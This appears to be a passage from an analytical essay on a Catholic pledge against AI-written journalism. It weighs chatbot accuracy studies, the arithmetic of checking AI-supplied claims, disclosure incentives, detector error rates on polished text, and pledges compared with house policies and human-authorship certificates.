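The EBU and BBC figures come from models that companies have since replaced, and people who pay often get better ones. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. That fits Sammons's view of the trend, but the trend depends on what one measures. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ten leading chatbots in NewsGuard's tests repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period they stopped declining to answer, which they had previously done 31% of the time, so they had more chances to be wrong.

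AI tools still made many errors in 2026 tests. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools with ten false pro-China claims, which the tools repeated 24% of the time in English. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published articles about them.

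Most of these testers deliberately chose hard or contested questions, so their percentages overstate how often AI goes wrong in ordinary research. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives a more balanced picture. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some simple factual ones. Many answers were accurate and reliable. Recurring faults included out-of-date information and answers that applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

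Chatbots could easily make that last mistake about the Church. Most American dioceses celebrate the Ascension on a Sunday, for example, but some keep it on the Thursday, so a single answer for the whole country will be wrong somewhere. None of these tests measured accuracy on Catholic doctrine. Chatbots may do better there than on the news, because doctrine changes slowly and much reliable text about it is available, but this is a guess. Even if it is right, they may still misquote that text.

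### Forty claims in one article

Even when AI has a low error rate, an article that relies on it for many facts can easily contain a mistake. Suppose a columnist takes 40 claims from AI for an article on the history of Lent, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one error is about 55%.

The 2% is an assumption, but a plausible one. If each answer in the EBU and BBC test had contained ten independent claims, a 2.2% error rate per claim would have put a mistake in 20% of the answers.

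Suppose 20 of the 40 claims are quotations, dates or doctrinal citations, and the columnist checks only those and corrects every mistake among them. How much this helps depends on where the errors are. If they are spread evenly, the 20 unchecked claims still have a 2% error rate. But errors may be concentrated in details such as exact wording and dates. The third row of the table shows the result if the error rate is 3.5% for the claims the columnist checks and 0.5% for the rest, which keeps the total before checking at 0.8 errors.

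| What the columnist checks | Expected errors left | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 55% |
| Quotations, dates and doctrinal citations, with errors spread evenly | 0.4 | 33% |
| Quotations, dates and doctrinal citations, with errors concentrated there | 0.1 | 10% |
| All 40 claims, catching every error | 0 | 0% |

Mirus and Clark can point to the second row. If errors are spread evenly, a columnist who checks half the claims still has a one-in-three chance of publishing a mistake. A columnist who checks "any and all" claims doesn't have to guess which ones are wrong. Checking everything is also practical for many articles. At two minutes a claim, checking all 40 takes 80 minutes, which may well be less time than the AI saved.

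Sammons's best reply is that some errors matter more than others. If the article gets the population of Assisi wrong, the magazine prints a correction and little harm is done, but an invented quotation from Leo XIV may mislead readers about what the Church teaches, and other writers may copy it. Checking quotations, dates and doctrinal citations takes 40 minutes and removes most of the serious risk. That seems enough for a short opinion piece, although the clause as written requires the full 80 minutes.

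Real errors also tend to come in groups. If a chatbot confuses St Catherine of Siena with St Catherine of Alexandria, half a dozen claims will be wrong. For the same average number of errors, fewer articles will contain any, but those that do will have more of them. Partial checking is also more effective than the table suggests. The two women lived about a thousand years apart, so checking a single date would expose the mix-up.

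Even a complete check can overlook missing context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement. For example, a chatbot might give the columnist five accurate quotations from a council but leave out the sentence that qualifies them. All five would pass the test in the clause, and the columnist would discover the omission only by reading more of the council's text than the chatbot had quoted.

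## Disclosure and detection

Readers usually have to take a columnist's word that she wrote her own column. The pledge asks signatories to be honest about AI, but its quoted clauses don't require them to label each article or let anyone check whether they used AI. Outsiders can check to some extent, because the best AI detectors now very rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. But detectors can't reliably distinguish an article that AI polished from one that AI wrote.

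### Three duties

Honesty could require three different things of a writer: not to pass off a machine's work as their own, to disclose the uses of AI that the rules permit, and to let other people check.

Signatories promise to use AI in an "honest way", which commits them not to present AI-generated work as their own, as a novelist would by putting his name on a chapter written by a chatbot.

It is less clear whether signatories must disclose permitted uses of AI. Mirus writes in the editor's note that signatories "practice transparency in their own work", but in that sentence they do so by making the public commitment. Readers can learn from a signature that no chatbot wrote a column, but not whether one found a letter of Augustine or transcribed an interview for it. Honesty may sometimes require disclosure too. Nobody is misled when a signatory doesn't mention a spell-checker, but if the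 clarifications allowed signatories to tighten their prose with AI, one who did this without disclosing it could mislead readers who had seen the "No AI writing!" banner.

The note and the quoted clauses contain no request that signatories let others check their compliance, for example by keeping drafts or answering an editor's questions. The clarifications may contain some requests of this kind. Elsewhere in Catholic publishing, *U.S. Catholic* has writers disclose AI use to its editors, the Catholic Media Association wants publications to tell their audiences, and *Crisis* checks every submission.

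People who sign a promise not to use AI sometimes use it anyway. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% still submitted at least one essay that AI had probably written most of. Signatories of the Pledge should keep their word far more often, since they volunteered and have reputations to lose, whereas the applicants were strangers competing for places.

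### How readers respond to disclosure

Mills and Russo (2026), in *The American Conservative’s AI Writing Policy*, cite a Pew survey in which 94% of respondents thought it important to know whether AI had generated a piece of media. But people often think less of a work once they learn that AI generated it.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, summarises 13 earlier experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing AI use lowered trust, whether or not people already suspected it, because they saw the work as less legitimate. The study also describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-made.

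This may not be prejudice, even though the paintings were the same. If Cameli and Morin are right that it matters who is speaking, a label gives the reader relevant information, and a parishioner can reasonably think less of a homily after learning that a chatbot wrote it.

Some experiments found smaller effects or none. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author line. The label did not systematically change average ratings, but it affected how much effort people thought the story had taken, and people enjoyed a story more when they thought somebody had worked at it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

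The amount of detail may matter too. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed version, but the sample may have been too small to detect a drop with the one-line version. Readers checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure, which is hardly a drawback for the pledge, since Leo wants people to check what AI tells them.

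If the result holds, the most detailed notices may reduce trust in a publication the most, which is awkward for the Catholic Media Association. Most of the sample notices from its ethics committee are single sentences, which seem fairly safe. But the committee also recommends stating the stage at which AI helped, and a notice that followed the IBM toolkit it points to would be even more detailed.

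The admissions study best indicates the size of the penalty, though it measured suspicion rather than disclosure. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written, both on six-point scales. With each step towards "very likely AI", the quality rating fell by about 0.11 points, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for measured quality and for whether a detector classed the essay as AI-written. An essay at the top of the suspicion scale therefore lost about half a point compared with one at the bottom. In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of a place by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. The programme had banned AI, so some of this may be a penalty for breaking the rules.

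### The incentive to stay silent

Disclosing AI use can leave a writer worse off than saying nothing. If two columnists each have AI tighten an article, as their magazine allows, the one who adds a notice loses some readers' trust. The other loses none unless somebody finds out.

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes social, cognitive and emotional obstacles to disclosure beyond embarrassment, including uncertainty about how others will judge AI's contribution and trouble remembering what it was. After a week of drafting, a writer may not know whether a phrase came from the chatbot. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their paper's title, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which is roughly what one would expect given these incentives.

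Disclosing to an editor avoids part of the problem, because readers never see the notice. But editors at *U.S. Catholic* may reject an article over significant AI use, which gives writers a different reason to hide it. For signatories, a general statement might work better than a notice on every article. A signatory who announces that AI transcribed an interview may look like a hypocrite to readers who know only the banner. A single page listing the permitted uses would inform those readers without making any one article look suspect, and the pledge's clarifications may already do much of this.

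### How detectors estimate authorship

Commercial AI detectors classify text by its style. Developers train a program on many texts known to be written by people or by AI, until it can tell them apart by small patterns in the wording. The program then estimates how closely a new text resembles each group. Pangram, one of the leading detectors, divides a text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines these into an overall score and a label. GPTZero, a competitor, estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, and picks the most likely.

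Detectors can wrongly mark human writing as AI-written (a false positive) or miss AI-written text (a false negative). Whoever runs the detector can often set the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI writing. According to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*, three commercial detectors were reasonably accurate on medium and long texts but less accurate below 50 words. Detection is therefore more reliable for an 800-word column than for a photo caption.

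General chatbots can now detect AI-generated text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models by giving them a text and a simple prompt. In a collection of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram's latest version. A chatbot can also give reasons, which helps an editor. These reasons need some care in religious publishing, because the models often treated an explicitly stated moral as a sign that AI had supplied the ideas, and homilies have traditionally stated their morals.

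### How accurate they are

The best detectors now perform very well on texts that are clearly human or clearly AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors and found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The open-source detector performed very poorly, and a summary of the research says it wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts. An editor who picks a free detector at random may do more harm than good.

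Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the passages came from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and all predated ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text. A smaller check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts.

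Finding no false positives in 495 passages is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%. In the largest test, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents, which suggests a rate below 0.04% for texts of that kind. One of the researchers works for Pangram, so the test isn't fully independent.

The admissions essays are closer to what an editor receives, since ordinary people wrote them for a real purpose. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants who applied before ChatGPT, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. The false-positive rate rose sharply when Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" verdicts as AI. They found no sign of more false positives among international applicants, although earlier research had found detectors biased against people writing in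 a second language.

Detectors agree less often on published journalism. Russell and colleagues took 500 newspaper articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-generated and ran them through GPTZero, which classed 108 of them as human. On 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, the two detectors disagreed 10 times. Nobody knows the true origin of those 108 articles, but many newspaper articles probably involve both a person and a machine, while most tests use text written entirely by one or the other.

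All these rates are for texts whose writers weren't trying to fool a detector. Writers who try are more likely to evade detection, so an unflagged text is weaker evidence of human authorship than the rates suggest.

### Edited and mixed text

The results are much less helpful when AI revises a person's writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 abstracts of published academic papers in four fields, including theology. They had an AI model rewrite each abstract to improve the prose and also write a new abstract from the paper itself.

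Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When AI had improved an abstract's prose, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When AI had written the abstract from scratch, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%. A flag is therefore good evidence that AI worked on the wording, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote the abstract or only polished the author's own.

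Theology had the highest rates. Pangram flagged 27% of unmodified theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues warn that such differences could be unfair to humanities writers, whose long, academic words tend to go with higher scores. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theological prose alone can't trigger it often. A simpler explanation is that many theologians now use AI to write or polish their abstracts, though the study can't confirm this. Academic abstracts are also a poor guide to how a detector would score a conversion story.

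People disagree about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their collections changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. Pangram's approach better suits a magazine that wants to allow light tidying, but the magazine's own limit may not match Pangram's.

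Detectors of AI prose are also poorly suited to catching a columnist who takes an argument from a chatbot and writes it up herself. Researchers have started to test for borrowed ideas. In a small sample of stories that people had written from AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, did so only 30% of the time. Because the sample contained only stories, editors shouldn't rely on this method for opinion columns yet.

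### *Crisis* and its 200 submissions

Sammons writes that *Crisis* was among the first in Catholic media to adopt an AI policy. *Crisis* runs every submission through an AI detector and uses the result as "a significant factor" in deciding whether to publish, so the detector helps enforce the human-only rule but does not alone determine the decision. *The American Conservative*, a political magazine, announced a similar practice the day after Sammons's article appeared. Mills and Russo explain that its editors use their own judgement together with "the best available tools".

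Editors shouldn't rely on their own judgement alone. The admissions officers would have picked out the AI essay about 70% of the time if shown one random AI essay and one random human essay. That is better than guessing, but much worse than a good detector.

How reliable a flag is also depends on how many of the submissions AI wrote. Suppose *Crisis* receives 200 submissions, 20 written by AI and 180 by people, and its detector catches 18 of the 20. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the detector also flags an average of 1.8 human articles, about 9% of all the articles it flags. If the rate is 5%, it flags nine human articles, a third of the total flagged.

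| AI-written articles among 200 | False-positive rate | AI-written articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Human share of flagged articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 9 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 52% |

The last row could describe a magazine that publishes mostly writers it has known for years. Because so few of them use AI to write, about half of the flags are false even with a 1% false positive rate. A flag on a trusted regular therefore deserves more doubt than the same flag on a stranger. The best detectors may have a false positive rate well below 1% on ordinary prose. At 0.1%, only about 1% of the flagged articles in the first case would be human-written.

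*Crisis* lets writers use AI to tighten their articles, which creates a further problem. Suppose 40 of the 180 human authors did so, and the detector flags 40% of them, near the bottom of the range that Karr and colleagues found for AI-polished abstracts. That adds 16 flags. With a 1% rate for the other 140 human articles, the total is now about 35 flags, about half of them for writers who followed the rules.

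The rewriting in that study was probably heavier than what Sammons means by tightening, so 40% may be too high for *Crisis*. Even at a lower rate, the detector may flag tightening that the policy permits, which gives writers who know this another reason not to disclose it. *The American Conservative* has less of a problem because it accepts no AI-generated prose.

### What to do after a flag

If a good detector flags a full-length article, an editor can reasonably think that AI probably wrote or reworked much of the wording. The editor can't determine from the flag who chose the claims, whether the author began with a complete draft, or whether the author meant to deceive anyone. An editor can conclude even less from a "mixed" verdict. Running a second detector helps a little, but two detectors trained on similar texts may make the same mistake.

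According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), the AI researcher Ethan Mollick posted in May that the Caribbean region's winning story in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize looked entirely AI-generated. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude about it, and Desai and colleagues recall that many people mocked the magazine for this.

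Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, avoided AI tools because of concerns about ownership and consent over unpublished work, and because detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. The foundation instead talked to all the regional winners about how they wrote, and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. After a month it announced that it was satisfied AI had not written the winning stories. The accused story later won the overall prize.

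The foundation didn't publish the drafts, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. Still, it looked at the right sort of evidence. Dated drafts can show how an argument changed as the writer worked, which a score for the finished text can't. Notes can show where the claims came from. Karr and colleagues similarly recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation.

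At *Crisis*, the most useful document would be the writer's draft from before AI tightened it. A writer who followed the policy should have had a complete human-written version at some point. An editor can compare that draft with the submission to see whether AI cut some padding or supplied the argument. The magazine could ask contributors to keep the draft, which would take almost no effort. Some honest writers overwrite their files or work on paper, so a missing draft shouldn't be treated as proof that a writer broke the policy.

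In conversation, an editor can ask the author why they chose one example over another, what they cut, and how they would answer an obvious objection. An author who worked out the argument can usually say more about it than the article does. The answers are better evidence of who worked out the argument than of who wrote the text, since an author may understand an argument perfectly and still have let a chatbot write it up. Nervous authors can answer badly, so it is best to begin by asking how they wrote the piece, without mentioning the score.

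If doubts remain, the editor can still decline the article, because no magazine has to publish a writer's work. The editor needs much stronger evidence than a flag to accuse the writer of deception or to warn other editors about them.

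## What a public promise adds, and why some decline to make one

An editor can rarely prove that a trusted columnist let a chatbot write her column, so the editor relies largely on her having good reasons to keep her word. A public pledge gives her another reason, because breaking it would embarrass her more than breaking a private resolution would. This only helps with breaches that somebody could discover. A magazine can be just as strict without signing anything, as *Crisis* is.

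### Pledge, policy, guideline and certificate

A pledge binds only the people who choose to sign it. Catholic Culture keeps the list of PAACCT signers and could presumably remove anyone who broke the promise, but the only other evident penalty is embarrassment.

An in-house policy binds people whether or not they like it. A writer who thinks the *Crisis* rules are silly still has to follow them to appear in the magazine, and the editors can turn an article down. The Vatican has such a policy for its own work. Fortune (2026) reports that the guidelines, in force since January 2025, require disclosure of AI-generated content, ban AI that conflicts with the Church's mission, and set up a five-member commission on compliance.

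A professional guideline, such as the Catholic Media Association's code, sets expectations for a whole trade but usually leaves enforcement to others, and compliance can be poor. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, cites a study that found only two declarations of AI use in 200 randomly chosen articles. Some of the other authors presumably had nothing to declare. But the blogger, who has trained over 30,000 researchers to use AI responsibly, writes that they often confess to using it more than they like to admit.

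Guidelines have more force when a contract repeats them. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, advises its members not to let AI write for them, but they are free to ignore this. However, the Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that authors normally promise in their publishing contracts that the text is original, which in copyright law means that a human created it. A publisher may therefore be able to cancel the contract of an author who hid more than a minimal amount of AI text.

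A certificate of human authorship is a licence to put a mark on a particular work. The best-known is the Guild's "Human Authored" mark for books. The Guild doesn't examine a book before it issues the mark, but it can take legal action against an author who lied.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge (PAACCT) | People and institutions that sign | Nobody named in the note or quoted clauses | Embarrassment, and perhaps removal from the list |
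| In-house policy (*Crisis*) | Everyone who writes for the magazine | The editors, with a detector | The editors can decline the article |
| Professional guideline (Catholic Media Association) | Members | Mainly the members themselves | Probably little, unless a contract repeats the rule |
| Certificate (Human Authored) | Authors who sign the licence | The Guild, through monitoring and reports from the public | Legal action and possibly damages |

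Of these four, only the in-house policy involves someone looking at each text before publication. The *Crisis* policy is therefore better evidence than a signature alone that a person wrote a particular article, though a magazine can have both.

### What a shared pledge can achieve

Readers seldom look up a magazine's rules on AI, and many publications don't have any. A list of signatories puts the information in one place, and because everyone on it has signed the same text, readers have to learn only once what the promise means. That works best if the text is clear, so a phrase like "non-AI-compromised sources" is a bigger problem in a shared pledge than in one magazine's policy, where the editor can explain it to contributors.

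A pledge may also help writers who are under pressure to use AI. Suppose a publisher tells a staff writer to produce ten saints' lives a week with a chatbot. If she refuses because she dislikes the software, the publisher may think she is being difficult. But if she has publicly promised not to write this way, giving in would damage her reputation, so the publisher has less reason to expect that she will. The publisher can still give the work to someone else, so her signature protects her much better when most of the other available writers have signed too.

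The same reasoning applies to magazines. An editor who refuses AI articles may worry about rivals who use them to publish five times as much. The editor has less reason to worry if most of those rivals have signed a pledge, though it does nothing about competitors outside Catholic media.

These benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence that such promises deliver them. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, knows of no studies showing that a certificate of human authorship raises a book's market value. She suspects such schemes appeal mostly to writers who feel insecure or want to display their opposition to AI, and she thinks having to signpost one's humanity may be a sign of weakness. But her copyeditor, a keen reader of fiction, told her she would value a reliable signal of human authorship. Catholic readers may value one more than most, at least for devotional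 writing.

### Why Sammons prefers his own words

Sammons objects to particular clauses, but he also has a general reason for not signing. He says he inherited an aversion to public pledges from his father, a public figure who had a policy of refusing all requests to sign them. Sammons is very particular about how he expresses his views, and an open pledge expresses its creator's thoughts "in his words and with his emphases". He might agree with a pledge's overall thrust and still disagree with many of its details.

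This is a good reason not to sign a statement of opinion, but a weaker one not to make a promise. Couples marry in words that the Church wrote, and few of them feel misrepresented. The substance of a promise is what the person agrees to do. PAACCT mixes promises with opinions, so Sammons can't promise to use AI responsibly without also appearing to endorse the claim about inherent harm. Mirus and Clark could have met much of his objection by putting the promises in one short text and their reasons in another.

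Sammons has also made his own public commitment through the *Crisis* policy, which is on the magazine's website in words he is happy with and states that people write the articles. The pledge would have added a common standard and some extra embarrassment if *Crisis* broke it. It would also have been harder to drop than a house policy, which an editor can revise quietly, because people might notice a name disappearing from a public list.

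Readers shouldn't conclude from a missing signature that a magazine uses AI. Friedman quotes an author with a similar worry, who asks whether bookshop customers will assume that AI created every book without a mark. A missing signature is stronger evidence of AI use when more of the publications that could honestly sign have done so. Suppose 20 of 100 Catholic publications publish AI-written articles, and none of those 20 sign. If a quarter of the other 80 sign, 80 publications remain off the list, and 20 of them, or 25%, publish AI writing. That is only slightly more than the 20% a reader would have assumed without the list.

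If 72 of the 80 signed, 20 of the 28 publications missing from the list, or 71%, would be ones that publish AI writing. So a very successful pledge would cast suspicion on editors like Sammons, who reject AI articles but dislike pledges. Readers who know his policy can dismiss that suspicion, but most won't have read it.

### When breaking the promise doesn't pay

Suppose a columnist is tempted to have a chatbot write a column that she has promised to write herself. Let *G* be what she would gain, *C* what exposure would cost her, and *p* the chance of exposure. Breaking the promise doesn't pay when

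*p* × *C* > *G*

If she stands to gain 5 and would lose 100 if exposed, any chance of exposure above 5% deters her. At 10%, her expected loss is 10, which is more than she would gain, while at 2% it is only 2.

A public promise mainly increases what the columnist loses if she is exposed. Without one, she might lose only 40, since some readers would be disappointed but nobody could accuse her of breaking her word. At a 10% chance of exposure, her expected loss would be 4, so using the chatbot would be worthwhile. If signing raises the loss to 100, the same 10% chance is enough to stop her. Signing may also make exposure more likely, because critics enjoy catching a hypocrite.

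None of this helps much with breaches that leave no trace, such as taking a thesis from a chatbot or failing to check a date that turned out to be right. The chance of exposure is close to zero, and no realistic penalty would make up for that.

False accusations also weaken the deterrent. If honest signatories face a chance *q* of being falsely accused, breaking the promise adds only (*p* − *q*) × *C* to the expected loss. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 6%, that comes to 4, which is again less than the gain from cheating. Good detectors produce far fewer false accusations than that, but rumours on social media may be less reliable.

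An accusation of using AI can do a writer severe harm even when the facts are in dispute. The publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain after allegations that AI had written it. Ballard denies using AI to write the book and says that someone she hired to edit it did. According to the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, publishers have already cancelled several books over supposed AI text, and many authors fear a wrongful accusation. An honest writer might reasonably hesitate to sign a pledge that her accusers could also hold against her.

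Conscience can bind a signatory even when there is no chance of exposure. If guilt alone counts as a loss of 4 for the columnist, a 2% chance of exposure is enough to deter her, because 2 + 4 is more than 5. The Catechism teaches that people must keep their promises when what they promised is morally just, so a Catholic who signs and then cheats has done wrong even if nobody ever notices. Conscience is probably the pledge's main protection against hidden breaches, but it doesn't help a sceptical reader, who can't see into the columnist's conscience. A false promise is also easy to make. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a cover artist who swore that no AI had been used to help make the art, which turned out to be untrue.

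### The Human Authored certificate

The Authors Guild tested its mark with members from January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to all authors with books published in the United States. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles (Publishers Weekly, 2026). The Society of Authors runs a British version. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that over 1,400 authors had joined it by September and registered more than 2,000 books. The Writers' Union of Canada launched its own in late November and had registered nearly 100 authors by the next morning. These numbers are respectable for new schemes but cover a tiny share of the books on sale, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark.

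The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* requires people to have written all but a trivial amount of the text. A spell-checker may change single words, but having AI rewrite full sentences disqualifies the book. An author may use AI for the title or the index. The mark must not appear on AI-generated cover art.

The Authors Guild seems to have become stricter about outlines. When it launched the wider programme in March, it said that using AI for research, brainstorming or outlining did not disqualify a book. It now accepts outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level", according to its FAQ, and considers using AI to develop characters and plot outside the spirit of the scheme even if the book contains no AI text. Catholic editors face the same difficulty with outlines.

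Unlike the pledge, the certificate doesn't require authors to check their AI research against other sources or to agree with any theory about why AI writing is harmful. Sammons could therefore certify a book without endorsing anyone's views on human thought. The certificate covers only books, so he couldn't use it for an article, but the Guild plans to extend it to shorter works.

To get the mark, an author signs a licence for each title and promises that the text qualifies. Authors who don't belong to the Guild also prove their identity and pay $10 a title. Each book gets a number in a public database. But the Guild doesn't test the text, so Friedman objects that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't entirely honest. Based on conversations with small presses, she suspects that between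 a quarter and a half of their books, especially non-fiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, replied that most authors are honest, and that few would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a false certificate. She added that much of the economy runs on enforceable promises that nobody checks beforehand. If a cheat gained $1,000 in sales and stood to lose $200,000, even a 1% chance of exposure would be more than enough to deter him.

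But a $200,000 loss isn't very likely. Rasenberger also says that a lawsuit costs the Guild at least six figures and that it has no large fund for litigation. The Guild would probably begin by sending a warning letter and asking retailers to remove the book. If a cheat expected to lose only $5,000 from this, the chance of exposure would have to be above 20% to deter them. Faking the mark would gain them little, though, if Friedman is right that it sells few extra books.

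The Guild could raise the chance of exposure by testing books. It says it knows of no truly reliable method. That is too pessimistic about books that AI wrote outright, but fair about books that AI only polished. A rival service, Verify My Writing, already uses the Pangram detector and offers a seal to texts that score at least 95 out of 100 for human writing.

Some supporters don't see proof as the purpose of certification. John Degen, who worked on the Canadian scheme, certified his own crime novel through the British one. He has years of drafts to support his claim that he wrote it himself, but Degen (2026), in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, describes the mark as a promise to readers and has no wish to prove himself to people who run prize-winning books through detectors. That promise will satisfy readers who already trust him, but those who have never heard of him have only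 the legal declaration to go on.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Church has promoted a public promise about AI before. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government ministry. The Rome Call's *The call* lists the six principles signatories commit to: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Cisco and Qualcomm joined later, as did the software company Salesforce in October 2025, according to the Vatican.

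It is much harder to tell whether a company has kept these principles than whether a magazine has published an AI-written article. The Call states that "AI must be reliable", but sets no standard of reliability. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) noted at the launch that the document required AI systems to be explainable "in principle" without specifying to whom. Kahn also expected critics to complain that it lacked enforcement. Microsoft and IBM, which both sell AI services, could sign without giving up any product. A Catholic publisher who signs PAACCT gives up a cheap source of articles, so the signature is better evidence of conviction.

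Mirus and Clark could usefully borrow the Rome Call's reporting requirement. The Rome Call's *Join Us* requires organisations to make concrete commitments and to report what they have done about them. The page mentions no outside inspector or penalty, so companies in effect assess themselves. Even so, a false report is a new lie that somebody has to write and approve. If each PAACCT signatory published a short yearly account of how it had used AI, readers would learn more than they can from a list of names, and a signatory who had drifted from the promise would have an occasion to notice.

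Church officials differ on how much such documents can do. In May 2026 Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, said that current debates about AI gave the Rome Call "very strong confirmation" (Rome Call, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026). A week earlier the head of another papal academy argued that an ethical code for AI is not enough and that "we must change the human heart" (USCCB, *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, 2026). PAACCT is better placed than the Rome Call to meet that concern, because individual writers can sign it, and they have consciences in a way that a company such as Microsoft does not.

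### Reception up to December 2026

The pledge has attracted little public discussion since Catholic Culture released its podcast episode about it on 14 October. By early December, news outlets seem to have reported no notable new signatories, no further refusals like Sammons's, and no one breaking the promise.

The lack of reported breaches is weak evidence that everyone has kept the pledge, because two months is a short time and nobody is publicly known to be checking. The first credible accusation will be a better test, because Catholic Culture will then have to decide whether to ask for drafts, accept the writer's word or remove the writer's name.
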